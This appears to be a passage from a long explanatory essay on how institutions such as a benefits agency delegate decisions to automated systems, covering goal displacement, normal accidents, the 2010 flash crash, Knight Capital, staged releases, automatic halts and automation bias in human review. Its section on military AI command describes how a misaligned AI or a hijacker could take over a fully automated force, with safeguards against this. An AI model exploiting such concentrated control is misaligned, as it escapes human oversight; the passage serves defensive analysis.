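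Some evidence suggests that the size of *a* depends on what people pass down. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* uses 2,363 questionnaires to study 215 departments. Control by watching how people work showed almost no consistency between levels, because local conditions shaped it. Control by results passed through three levels with relatively little loss.

This gives the benefits agency a reason to pass the goal down as measurable results and let each level work out its own methods. Williamson's model also assumes that each level hears the goal only from the level above. The agency can avoid part of the loss by giving the engineer and the caseworker the minister's own text, so that they don't depend on a fifth retelling, though they may still misread the text.

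### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Williamson's model concerns people who are under orders, but a programme that crosses several organisations also needs the consent of people who are not. The classic account is *Implementation*, the 1973 book by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky about a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. Under the plan, as O'Toole (2011) describes it in *The EDA in Oakland*, the US Economic Development Administration would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a company leasing the new premises would expand and hire minority workers. The programme was funded, local actors seemed to favour it and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened.

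Pressman and Wildavsky attributed the programme's failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", above all the number of agreements it had to obtain and keep. They counted about 70. If every agreement is necessary and each has an independent probability p of success, the programme succeeds with probability p^70. That is about one in six million if p is 80%, 2.8% if p is 95%, and 49% if p is 99%.

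Many government programmes work, so something must be wrong with this arithmetic, which implies that almost none should. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that agreements affect one another and that officials who are refused can ask again. If each of the 70 agreements has an 80% chance on each try and officials may try three times, the chance of getting a given agreement rises to 99.2%, and the chance of getting all 70 rises from one in six million to 57%. This assumes that a refusal doesn't lower the chance of the next try, which is optimistic if the refusal was on principle. Officials can also bundle several approvals into one negotiation, drop the parts of a programme that need the most consent, or first win over the people whose support will sway others.

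Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, retested the original model and found no empirical basis for its probabilities. The model also fits only one special case of how governments carry out programmes. Alexander suggests that success may require organisations to depend on each other. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted the theory to the story afterwards.

We therefore cannot forecast whether a programme will succeed by multiplying the odds of each agreement, but the number of agreements still affects how long it takes. If each try has an 80% chance of success and officials make one try a month, 70 agreements reached one after another take 87.5 months on average, or more than seven years. Bundling them into ten packages with the same odds cuts the average to about a year.

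Persistence can also alter the programme itself, which neither calculation takes into account. Each party may ask for a change as a condition of its consent, so a programme could collect all 70 signatures and no longer serve its original purpose. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, notes that scholars in several fields have begun to study what lies between a government's intentions and its performance. An investigator should do the same, and compare the version that emerged with the stated goal, however many approvals it collected.

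### When the measure replaces the goal

Goals stated as results may pass down a hierarchy better than instructions about how to work, but the people at the bottom can become attached to the number or the rule and forget its purpose. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) called this the displacement of goals. In his account, a bureaucracy needs reliable staff, so it encourages strict devotion to the rules. The staff come to treat the rules as absolute and cannot adapt to cases the rule-writers did not foresee. The habits that make the office efficient in general then make it inefficient in those cases.

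Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen in 1927, but he needed five years' continuous residence in the United States to receive his papers. The naturalisation bureau held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American ship, as a member of an American expedition, to a region that America claimed. The bureau explained that treating the base there as American soil would intrude on international questions. The rule was presumably meant to show attachment to the country, but it excluded a man who had already shown considerable attachment.

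Merton traced officials' devotion to rules partly to their careers. Officials who expect steady promotion and a pension for following the rules have good reason to be timid about exceptions. Software has no career incentives, but it applies rules just as literally to cases nobody foresaw.

Goal displacement can occur without any numbers. A related problem arises with a proxy measure, a countable quantity that people use in place of the goal they really mean. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law in a shorter form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants in 2018, all of which could affect the benefits agency:

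- **Regressional:** The contractor tests twenty versions of the scoring model on a small sample and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Part of its lead was luck, so it does worse in use.
- **Extremal:** Faster decisions go with better service when the average falls from 30 days to 14. Pushed down to a few minutes, speed means that nobody has read the file.
- **Causal:** Few appeals usually accompany few wrongful refusals. A manager who lengthens the appeal form gets fewer appeals and exactly as many wrongful refusals.
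- **Adversarial:** The contractor earns a bonus for claims closed within 14 days, and starts closing difficult ones as "incomplete" on day 13.

Only the last of these involves anyone gaming the measure. An agency that looks only for cheats will miss the other three.

Pursuing a proxy for a goal can cause serious harm, as it did at the Bristol Eye Hospital in England. The government had set a target for how long new patients waited for a first appointment. The hospital improved its performance and met the target partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Evidence given to a House of Commons committee in 2003 attributed at least 25 patients' loss of sight over two years to those delays. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood say the figure is probably an underestimate.

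Publishing the number of late follow-ups beside the waiting time would have shown the damage much sooner. This is why the agency's table reports two kinds of error alongside speed. These measures catch only harms that someone anticipated, so reviewers should also read some whole files without a checklist.

### Telling learning from drift

A stated goal makes departures visible, but a departure may be an improvement. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg defines the strategy an organisation has actually pursued as a pattern in its stream of actions. In *Tracking Strategies*, he used that definition to follow organisations over three or four decades, and one of them over a century and a half. A strategy is deliberate if the leaders intended the pattern, and emergent if it formed without their intending it or in spite of what they intended.

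Mintzberg and Waters (1985) treat these as two ends of a continuum, with real strategies in between. The planned strategy is near the deliberate end, with leaders setting out precise intentions and controlling how others carry them out. Under an "umbrella" strategy, leaders set boundaries and let others decide how to act within them. The "unconnected" strategy is further from the deliberate end, with one part of an organisation developing its own pattern, sometimes against central policy.

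Suppose some caseworkers at the agency start phoning employers when a letter is missing, although the manual tells them to write. They get answers in a day. The engineer's three-document limit also started with staff, without a plan, and it led to wrongful refusals. Comparing either practice with the manual shows only that someone departed from it.

Strict obedience to a plan can go wrong too. Drawing on a long-running study of strategic management, Johnson (1988), in *Rethinking incrementalism*, calls one danger "strategic drift". An organisation keeps adjusting its strategy in small steps that suit its history and culture, while its environment changes faster. *Strategic drift* (Sammut-Bonnici, 2014) lists symptoms such as selling what the company already makes instead of finding out what customers want. It also links inattention to the outside world to having enjoyed a monopoly, as a benefits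 agency does with its claimants.

In strategic drift, practice may still follow the stated goal, but the goal itself is outdated. This differs from the gradual drift that concerns an overseer, in which practice moves away from the goal. If more and more claimants had earnings that changed weekly, the agency could pay everyone by day 14 and still pay amounts that were out of date, without any change in its measures. The goal statement therefore needs a review date, and someone outside the agency should take part in the review.

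To separate authorised revision from drift, the investigator can put these questions to each departure:

1. Does it change only the method, or does it also alter the purpose, ranking, trade-off, limits or measures?
2. If it alters any of these, did the person entitled to change them decide to do so?
3. Did that person know the expected effect on the other aims, and have a real alternative?
4. Does a dated record give the reason, the expected result and what would lead to a reversal?

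The telephone calls pass at the first question as long as the results stay within the limits, and the agency should probably rewrite its manual. The three-document limit does not pass, because it traded accuracy for speed against the minister's ranking. The engineer meant to change only a method, and the minister never heard of the change. The third question is meant to prevent approval without real review.

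Sometimes a minister will approve a change that has already been running for months. She may be right to, but the record should show when the change began. Otherwise any drift can become policy as soon as someone notices it. The agency should also keep the first version of the goal. A minister could raise the limit on wrongful refusals from 1% to 1.2%, then 1.5%, then 2%, properly recording each revision. All three would be authorised, but voters would still want to know that the limit had doubled. Statistical monitoring is needed to judge whether a change in the measured error rate is more than chance variation.

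### Commander's intent

Requiring central approval for every departure would protect the goal but bring back the delays of Oakland. Armed forces face a harsher version of this problem, because a unit may lose contact with headquarters just when its orders stop making sense. They address it with a statement called the commander's intent. Under US Army doctrine, a commander briefly states an operation's purpose, key tasks and intended end state, so that leaders two levels down understand them. If the plan fails, those leaders can improvise towards the same end without new orders.

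Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that supplies can cross. The river floods and makes the bridge impassable, but a crossing two miles north is still usable. A captain who knows only the order stays at the bridge, while one who knows its purpose moves to the crossing and can expect neighbouring units that also know the purpose to understand why. This is close to what Mintzberg and Waters call an umbrella strategy.

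Communicating a commander's intent works less reliably than military doctrine suggests. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000), Lawrence Shattuck, an American army officer, reported giving company commanders their battalion commander's orders and then changing the situation. Their responses matched what the battalion commander wanted in only about a third of cases. The officers had similar training and could ask for clarification in the ordinary course of their work. Armies try to catch misunderstandings beforehand with a "backbrief", in which subordinates explain to the commander how they plan to carry out the order.

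An automated delegate can use a statement of intent only if it can represent the purpose separately from the task. The agency's scoring model cannot do this. It produces a number from a claim, and the minister's ranking affects that number only if engineers build it into the training data, the objective or the threshold. The AI agent can read the statement but, like a person, may not act on it. If the contractor trains the agent on drafts that hurried caseworkers approved, the training rewards drafts that are easy to approve, regardless of the minister's statement.

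The agent would also have to notice when an instruction no longer serves its purpose, and know when to stop and ask. Santoro imagines a city that lets its management system set its own intermediate objectives. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, though no single decision is clearly wrong. A human subordinate might eventually ask the mayor whether this was what she wanted. Engin and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully reduce such practical judgement to rules. They leave open whether machines can exercise it, but argue that someone must remain accountable for the decision either way.

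The agency can test its agent much as Shattuck tested officers. It would prepare claims in which the literal instruction and the purpose conflict, such as a file with a deadline tomorrow and an employer's letter due the day after. The minister's staff would write down in advance what they would want the agent to do, including when it should ask. The agency would then run each case many times and count how often the agent's response matched the staff's answer. It should give the same cases to caseworkers, because if they match the staff's answers only a third of the time, much of the fault may lie in how the minister has stated her intent.

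## How to choose what to delegate and limit sudden failures

An AI agent that follows the minister's intent in tests can still do great harm if its errors spread faster than anyone can stop them. Before delegating a decision, an institution needs to know how an error would spread through the rest of the system and how much damage it could do.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half the reactor core melted. He explains in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* that every part of a system can fail, including its procedures and operators, so designers add alarms, buffers and spare parts. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw and defeat these safeguards. Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had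 happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled each one separately, but together they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Perrow's theory rests on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In a system with high interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that designers cannot foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage is complex in this sense, while an assembly line is mostly linear. In a tightly coupled system, parts are linked so directly that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can replace an absent teacher and a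 dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision. Perrow argues that systems with both properties will eventually have accidents that no amount of effort could prevent. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

Perrow's chart places welfare agencies near universities, among the complex but loosely coupled organisations. Automation can tighten that coupling, because a fault in a model that scores every claim affects the whole day's intake.

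A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, while a complex system needs local discretion, because only the people closest to an unexpected combination of failures can make sense of it. Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible for one organisation to do both. He found that risky systems usually tended towards central control, and the only clear solution he saw was to redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled, which would make them somewhat less efficient. He wanted society to abandon those with the greatest potential for catastrophe if nobody could redesign them.

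The theory covers fewer disasters than people often assume. Perrow regarded Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as avoidable because people had made large mistakes, and he says the same of Fukushima in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*. He also points out that a catastrophe needs many conditions to coincide. After the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly if the wind, the warning time or the number of people nearby had been different. An institution may therefore have avoided disaster because of circumstances rather than good management.

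### The case for high reliability

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful view. Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the work in the mid-1980s, and Karl Weick soon joined them, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They studied organisations that ran hazardous operations for long periods with few serious accidents, including two aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, were surprised by how flexibly its crew worked from day to day.

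This suggests that organisations can resolve Perrow's dilemma by centralising goals and culture but decentralising decisions. People who have trained together and share the same priorities can act alone without working at cross-purposes. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the traits Weick found in such organisations, including priority for safety, backup systems, constant training (often through simulation) and a culture that keeps people watchful.

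Scott Sagan tested both theories against the records of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The organisations in charge had disciplined staff and strong reasons to avoid mistakes, so high reliability theory should have fit them well. Sagan examined episodes such as the alert during the Cuban missile crisis and the crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland. He found that an unstable pilot had deliberately turned on both arming switches for his aircraft's nuclear bombs, and that false warnings during the Cuban crisis had made pilots and radar operators believe the United States was under attack.

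Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the records better. Perrow credits him with also improving the theory by showing how the interests of groups inside the nuclear forces made training ineffective and prevented people from learning from accidents. In later work, Sagan argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, which melted part of the core.

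The dispute continues partly because the evidence allows two readings. No accident has started a nuclear war, which a defender of high reliability can count as success. Sagan put this down largely to luck and to the good sense of individuals. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, likewise warns in *A Limit to Safety* (2023) against inferring future safety from the absence of nuclear detonations in populated areas since 1945. The theories are also hard to refute. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable doesn't specify when they will happen, so a long safe record does not contradict it, while supporters of high reliability can say that any organisation that has a serious accident had already stopped being highly reliable.

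Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides. They argue that the Berkeley group's examples were never tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time, and the aircraft carriers were on peacetime exercises, when officers could delay or divert a flight. Perrow agrees that separation rules made air traffic control less tightly coupled. If so, slack may contribute as much as culture to the safety of these organisations.

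Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because the main remedy he considers is adding backups, which make a system more complex. Engineers can also simplify a system, separate its parts or remove the hazard. They can give a ship lifeboats without foreseeing every way it might sink. This seems the most useful point for an institution deciding what to delegate, because the institution can loosen a link between parts or limit the damage without first settling whether accidents are inevitable.

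### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones industrial average, an index of large American companies' share prices, fell about 700 points in 20 minutes and then bounced back (ThinkAdvisor, *Flash Crash Panel Meets to Review CFTC-SEC Report*, 2010). Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and published their final findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

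They traced the fall to one large sale. When traders were already nervous, an investment firm used a program to sell $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on an index of 500 American companies. The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

This setting created a feedback loop. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts, soon held more than they wanted and began selling them to one another. Trading volume rose although few outside buyers had arrived, and the program sold faster in response. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. At 2:45 p.m. the exchange's software halted trading in it for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

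Meanwhile, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), New York Stock Exchange quotes in 1,665 securities were arriving 5 to 20 seconds late or more. The delays began at 2:44 p.m. and lasted more than five minutes, during which people relying on those quotes could not see current prices.

Safety researchers use the term "latent condition" for a weakness that exists long before an event exposes it. The crash had at least two: a selling program with no price limit and a data feed that could not keep up with record traffic. Neither would do much harm on a quiet day. The crash resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, since much of the damage came from traders' programs reacting to one another. It is not a pure case, because a price limit might have prevented it and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market that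 day.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order-routing software cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 its engineers wrote new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

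When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started the old code. Without its counter, the code kept trading after it had bought or sold enough. It was supposed to fill 212 customer orders, but it made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

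The firm missed several chances to limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the software sending the orders, so trading continued until the positions were worth more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight also had no written procedure for such incidents, and its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Restoring an earlier version is often a good remedy, but here it made the problem worse because the flagged orders then started the old code on those servers as well.

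Knight had installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but this gave little protection because the trading programme that used the code did not open until 1 August, when every server began handling its orders at once. A staged release limits harm only if the first stage handles real work and someone compares the results before the next stage begins.

The SEC concluded that double-checking the installation could have averted the episode. By Perrow's definition, this was a preventable accident rather than a normal one, but tight coupling turned a copying mistake into a loss of about $10 million for every minute the software ran. Knight had also had a warning ten months earlier, when test data left in a live system cost it nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

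### When subordinates must wait for permission

Responding to such failures by requiring a superior's approval for more decisions adds to the superior's workload, which can make matters worse. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (Hubbard, Kott and Martin, 2016) shows how this can happen by simulating a headquarters that sends commands to people in the field. The busier the headquarters, the more commands it gets wrong. Each wrong command causes problems in the field, and people there send back requests for new decisions.

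Let x be the number of decisions the headquarters must make in a period. The fraction it gets wrong follows an S-shaped curve,

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − a)/b)),

where a is the workload at which half the decisions are wrong, and b determines how gradually errors rise around that point. If u is the number of new orders arriving from above, and each wrong command leads to K further requests, then the workload after one exchange with the field is

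u + K·x·f(x).

Suppose a = 100, b = 10 and K = 3. With 55 new orders a period, the workload settles at about 57, and the headquarters gets 1.4% of its decisions wrong. With 65 new orders, the workload rises to 71 after one exchange, then 76, 84 and 105. By then more than six decisions in ten are wrong, and the next exchange takes the workload to 265. The 18% increase in orders causes this failure without any drop in the staff's skill or effort.

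If people in the field can correct more of the errors themselves, K falls. At K = 1, the same 65 orders produce a steady workload of about 68, with fewer than 4% of decisions wrong.

Hubbard and colleagues also simulated a hierarchy of several levels. Its error rate stayed almost constant as work increased, then rose abruptly. An overloaded unit sent more requests to its superior, which also became overloaded and passed errors down to other subordinates. Adding a component that shifted work away from overloaded units let the network handle more work before it collapsed. In several experiments, warning signs appeared well before the collapse, so an institution may benefit from monitoring the number of repeat requests as well as the error rate.

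Hubbard and colleagues recommend command by negation, in which a subordinate announces an action and goes ahead unless the superior objects. Under command by permission, the subordinate waits for an answer, so work stops if an overloaded superior ignores the request. The benefits agency could let caseworkers pay wrongly refused claimants without first asking a supervisor.

Under command by negation, however, a superior who is too busy to answer has in effect approved the action. That may be acceptable for a payment but not for an air strike. An institution can limit its superiors' workload by requiring permission only for the few decisions it could not undo.

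Hubbard and colleagues deliberately kept their simulations simple and offer them as a source of ideas to test, not as firm recommendations. They note that psychologists have often shown the trade-off between speed and accuracy in individuals, but that conclusive evidence is scarce for more complex work, such as team decisions. The model therefore gives a reason to look for a tipping point in a real office, but it cannot predict where it will be.

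### Single points of failure in armed forces

Machines can handle far more orders than people can, so delegating to them may relieve overload. But Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that it creates a different danger. In an army, many people pass down an order such as "take and hold this island" and break it into smaller orders. They are supposed to obey, but they have a little room for judgement. They can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. This makes it hard for one corrupted commander to use the whole force for a catastrophic purpose.

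Torges asks what happens if perfectly obedient machines replace these people one layer at a time. This has begun at the bottom, with crewed aircraft that each direct several autonomous drones. A lead drone could then take over from the person coordinating the others, and further machines could replace the levels above. In the extreme case, only the person at the top remains. Anyone who controlled that position, whether a hacker or a commander staging a coup, would control the whole force. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could also use such a position. The danger begins long before the extreme case, because a handful of commanders or machines is easier to compromise than a thousand.

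There is still a strong case for more central control. Torges accepts that a fully automated force would act with extraordinary speed and coherence, and expects competition between states to push them towards building one. In Williamson's model of control loss, if machines preserved 99% of an intention at each of five hand-offs, 95% of it would remain at the end, compared with 59% if people preserved 90% each time. That would appeal to a minister whose policies have been diluted on their way down a hierarchy. Independent judgement isn't always a safeguard either, as the pilot who turned on his aircraft's arming switches showed. But the same chain of machines would also preserve 95% of a corrupted order.

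Torges draws on nuclear command for three kinds of safeguard that could keep much of this coherence while reducing the danger:

- **Integrity of command:** The force acts only on genuine orders, which it verifies by cryptography.
- **Containment:** No single person or machine can reach more than a limited share of the force, and the parts do not all have the same vulnerability.
- **Soundness of command:** More than one party must agree before the force acts, or those lower down can refuse an order on narrow grounds such as illegality.

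Splitting 1,000 drones among ten commanders, for example, would limit a thief with one commander's codes to 100 of them. But if all the drones ran the same faulty software, an attacker might still take them all. Another drawback is that the ten commanders would have to coordinate.

Commanders have good reason to want the first two safeguards, which protect their own control. Torges expects them to resist the third, which restricts them and normally needs their consent. This is an important weakness, because genuine codes don't stop a coup by the person entitled to use them. A legislature could require a second approval, but it would have to act before control became too concentrated for anyone to enforce the rule.

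The article's argument is based on how military command works and how states protect nuclear weapons, not on tests of an automated army. It also assumes perfect obedience, which is an extreme case. Designers could build machines to refuse some orders, and Torges's third safeguard relies partly on this.

A benefits agency needs simpler versions of the same protections. It can accept only software updates signed by two named people, roll out each update in stages, and let staff refuse unlawful instructions. The ability to refuse matters more as staff numbers fall. When 50 caseworkers approve drafts from one AI agent, their decisions may all reflect that agent's judgement alone.

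### Deciding what to delegate

An institution should first ask whether it can undo a decision. The benefits agency can still pay a claimant late, but the money won't restore a home the claimant has already lost. The agency should next ask how quickly it must act, and whether outside events or its own rules set the deadline. It should weigh the harm an error would do, to the claimant as well as to the budget, only after answering those questions. Starting with that harm encourages people to average over many cases, so that many small savings obscure a rare but irreversible loss.

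| Decision | Can the agency undo it? | How soon must it act? | Cost of an error | What to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind a claimant to send a document | Yes | Within days | A needless letter | The AI agent acts alone |
| Pay a new claim | Partly; the claimant may have spent the money | Usually within 14 days | Lost public money, or a debt for the claimant | The agent pays small amounts alone; staff check a random sample |
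| Refuse a new claim | Partly; late payment may not repair the harm | Usually within 14 days | An entitled person receives nothing | The agent gathers evidence; a caseworker reads the file and decides |
| Stop an existing payment | Partly, as with a refusal | Rarely urgent | Someone suddenly loses their income | The agent may only flag the case; a caseworker contacts the claimant first |

The last two rows help only if the caseworker has the time and information to disagree.

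Decisions that are both urgent and irreversible are the hardest to delegate. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose that armed forces vary a system's autonomy with the mission, with deeper human involvement where the risk is high and more autonomy, with safeguards, where time is short. Shooting down an approaching aircraft may meet both conditions, and their proposal does not say which should take priority. Sometimes the institution can gain time by changing the system around the decision, for example with earlier warning. If it cannot, it should at least settle in advance which actions a machine may take, and accept responsibility for them.

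The benefits agency can hold each refusal for a day before sending the letter and still keep its 14-day promise. This loosens the coupling, because staff who find a fault within that day can cancel the refusals before any claimant is harmed.

### Releasing a change in stages

Once the agency has decided what to delegate, it can limit how far an error spreads by first releasing an update to a random share of claims. The faulty update in the earlier example, which wrongly refuses 5% of claims, would affect 5,000 people in ten working days at full release. If the agency first released it to a random tenth of claims, it would affect 500 people in the same period.

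Staging also makes the fault easier to find if reviewers sample from the trial group. Suppose they check 100 claims a day and normally find wrongful refusals in 0.6% of them. If all 100 come from the trial group, they should find five or six wrongful refusals a day instead of about one every two days. If they sample from the agency's whole intake, only about ten claims will come from the trial group, and the fault will add an average of one error every two days, which reviewers could easily mistake for chance.

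The tenth of claims used in the trial must be a fair sample, because an update tested only on simple claims may fail on difficult ones. A small trial will also miss some faults, such as those that appear only under full load or affect one claimant in 50,000. The agency should therefore increase the share gradually and decide in advance what evidence it needs for each increase, before people become impatient to finish.

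### Halts that work without a meeting

A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach each day, and an automatic halt limits how long the fault lasts. Knight had a limit on the account that was filling up but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. By contrast, the exchange's five-second pause on 6 May 2010 needed no one's approval.

The benefits agency might count refusals in each batch of 1,000 claims, which takes about 48 minutes to process at full release. Suppose a batch normally has 200 refusals, and the software stops issuing decisions if the count reaches 240. If only chance affected the count, a false alarm would occur roughly once in a hundred working days. The faulty update would raise the average to 250, which would trigger the halt in the first batch nearly four times in five, and within two batches about 95% of the time. By then, the fault would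 usually have affected 50 to 100 people.

Real claims vary for reasons other than chance. If a large employer closes, many people may apply at once under unusual circumstances, so the agency should set the limit from its own past figures. This halt would also miss an update that wrongly refused some people and wrongly paid as many others. More alarms do not always help, since people may not read them, as happened with Knight's 97 emails. Williams and Yampolskiy note that conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion at Three Mile Island. A few alarms that stop the system are probably more useful than many that send a message. Any caseworker should also be able to stop the system without first proving a fault.

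### Manual fallback and rehearsal

The ability to stop the software is useful only if the agency can tolerate the consequences. If a manual decision takes 20 minutes, the 50 caseworkers can each make 24 in an eight-hour day, or 1,200 in total. The other 8,800 claims each day join a queue, which reaches 44,000 after five days. A manager who foresees this will hesitate to stop the software, and may keep it running even when it is faulty because the backlog looks worse.

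The agency therefore needs a fallback that it can sustain. It could keep the previous version of the software ready to run, after checking that it still works with current data and settings, a check that Knight did not make. Caseworkers could take the claims of people closest to losing their homes, while others receive a provisional payment. The minister should approve the order of priority before a failure, since it determines who waits. The agency must also pay to keep enough staff who know how to decide a claim without a draft, which reduces the savings expected from automation.

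The agency can test these safeguards by putting a harmless copy of a faulty update into a test system, without telling most of the staff, and measuring how long they take to notice it, stop it and begin deciding claims by hand. Someone outside the office should run the exercise, since Sagan found that groups with an interest in the result could make training useless. The test data must stay out of the live system. Knight lost $7.5 million in 2011 after one of its trading desks used data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to quote prices on Monday morning.

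## How to test whether human review changes decisions

An automatic halt can stop a fault that suddenly raises the number of refusals, but only the caseworker who signs the letter can catch a single wrong draft before it goes out. Many governments rely on such a person. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes keeping a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on AI in government. An institution can measure whether that person changes any decisions, and the easiest way to start is to measure how much time they have for review.

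The earlier figure of 2.4 minutes per draft assumed that the invented agency's 50 caseworkers spend eight hours a day checking drafts. Six hours is more realistic after phone calls and meetings. That gives 300 hours a day for 10,000 claims, or 108 seconds each. If a proper check of a draft against its file takes 12 minutes, the caseworkers can check 1,500 claims a day and have no time for the other 8,500. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to a summary by the university's Ford School (2025).

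If caseworkers spent the same 300 hours reading only the day's 2,000 refusals, each refusal would get nine minutes. Giving each one the full 12 minutes would take 67 caseworkers. An agency that will not pay for that many should admit that it reviews only a sample. This arithmetic can show that real review is impossible, but having enough time doesn't guarantee that review works, because a caseworker may not use the 12 minutes well.

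### What a reviewer needs besides time

A reviewer also needs access to the evidence, the skill to judge it, the authority to refuse, and the assurance that refusing will not count against them. If any of these is missing, the review may be only a formality.

Reviewers need access to evidence that the machine did not select. The caseworker who refused the woman with the employer's letter saw only the three documents the AI agent had used. Evidence may also exist in the institution without reaching the person who decides. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the US military missed an analyst's note before a strike on an Iranian school. An investigator can check access by sitting beside a caseworker and timing how long it takes to open the whole file.

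To test caseworkers' skill, the agency can give them claims without a draft. To test their authority, the investigator should ask for the last ten drafts they rejected and find out whether a supervisor reinstated any. Penalties for rejecting a draft are often small and built into the software. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it requires a ten-minute form, a caseworker could handle five or six other claims in the time each rejection takes. A caseworker with a daily quota will notice that, even if nobody criticises them for disagreeing.

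### Why monitoring a good machine is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why these conditions tend to get worse as automation improves. Designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced by the time an emergency calls for unusual skill. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on skills their operators had gained from earlier manual work, which the next generation would never acquire.

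Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise tick a box marked "I have reviewed this file" without taking in what the file says.

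Bainbridge also identified a problem that more staff would not fix. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, people cannot check its reasoning as it works and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the institution installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why a person should overrule it.

Her remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At the benefits agency, each caseworker might decide a few claims a week without a draft, which would also preserve the skills needed for the manual fallback. *Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on studies of process plants and flight decks, and a benefits office may differ. But Strauch (2017), a retired American transport accident investigator, concluded in a review that the issues it raised were still unresolved,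 despite much research and many accident investigations.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. In a 2010 review of the experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and reported that training and instructions did not prevent it. A related problem, complacency, appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention. Reminding busy caseworkers to stay alert will therefore probably not help the benefits agency much.

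People also miss things because they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images, a task loosely modelled on luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same is true of people reviewing drafts, then as a model improves and its errors become rarer, reviewers will miss a larger share of them.

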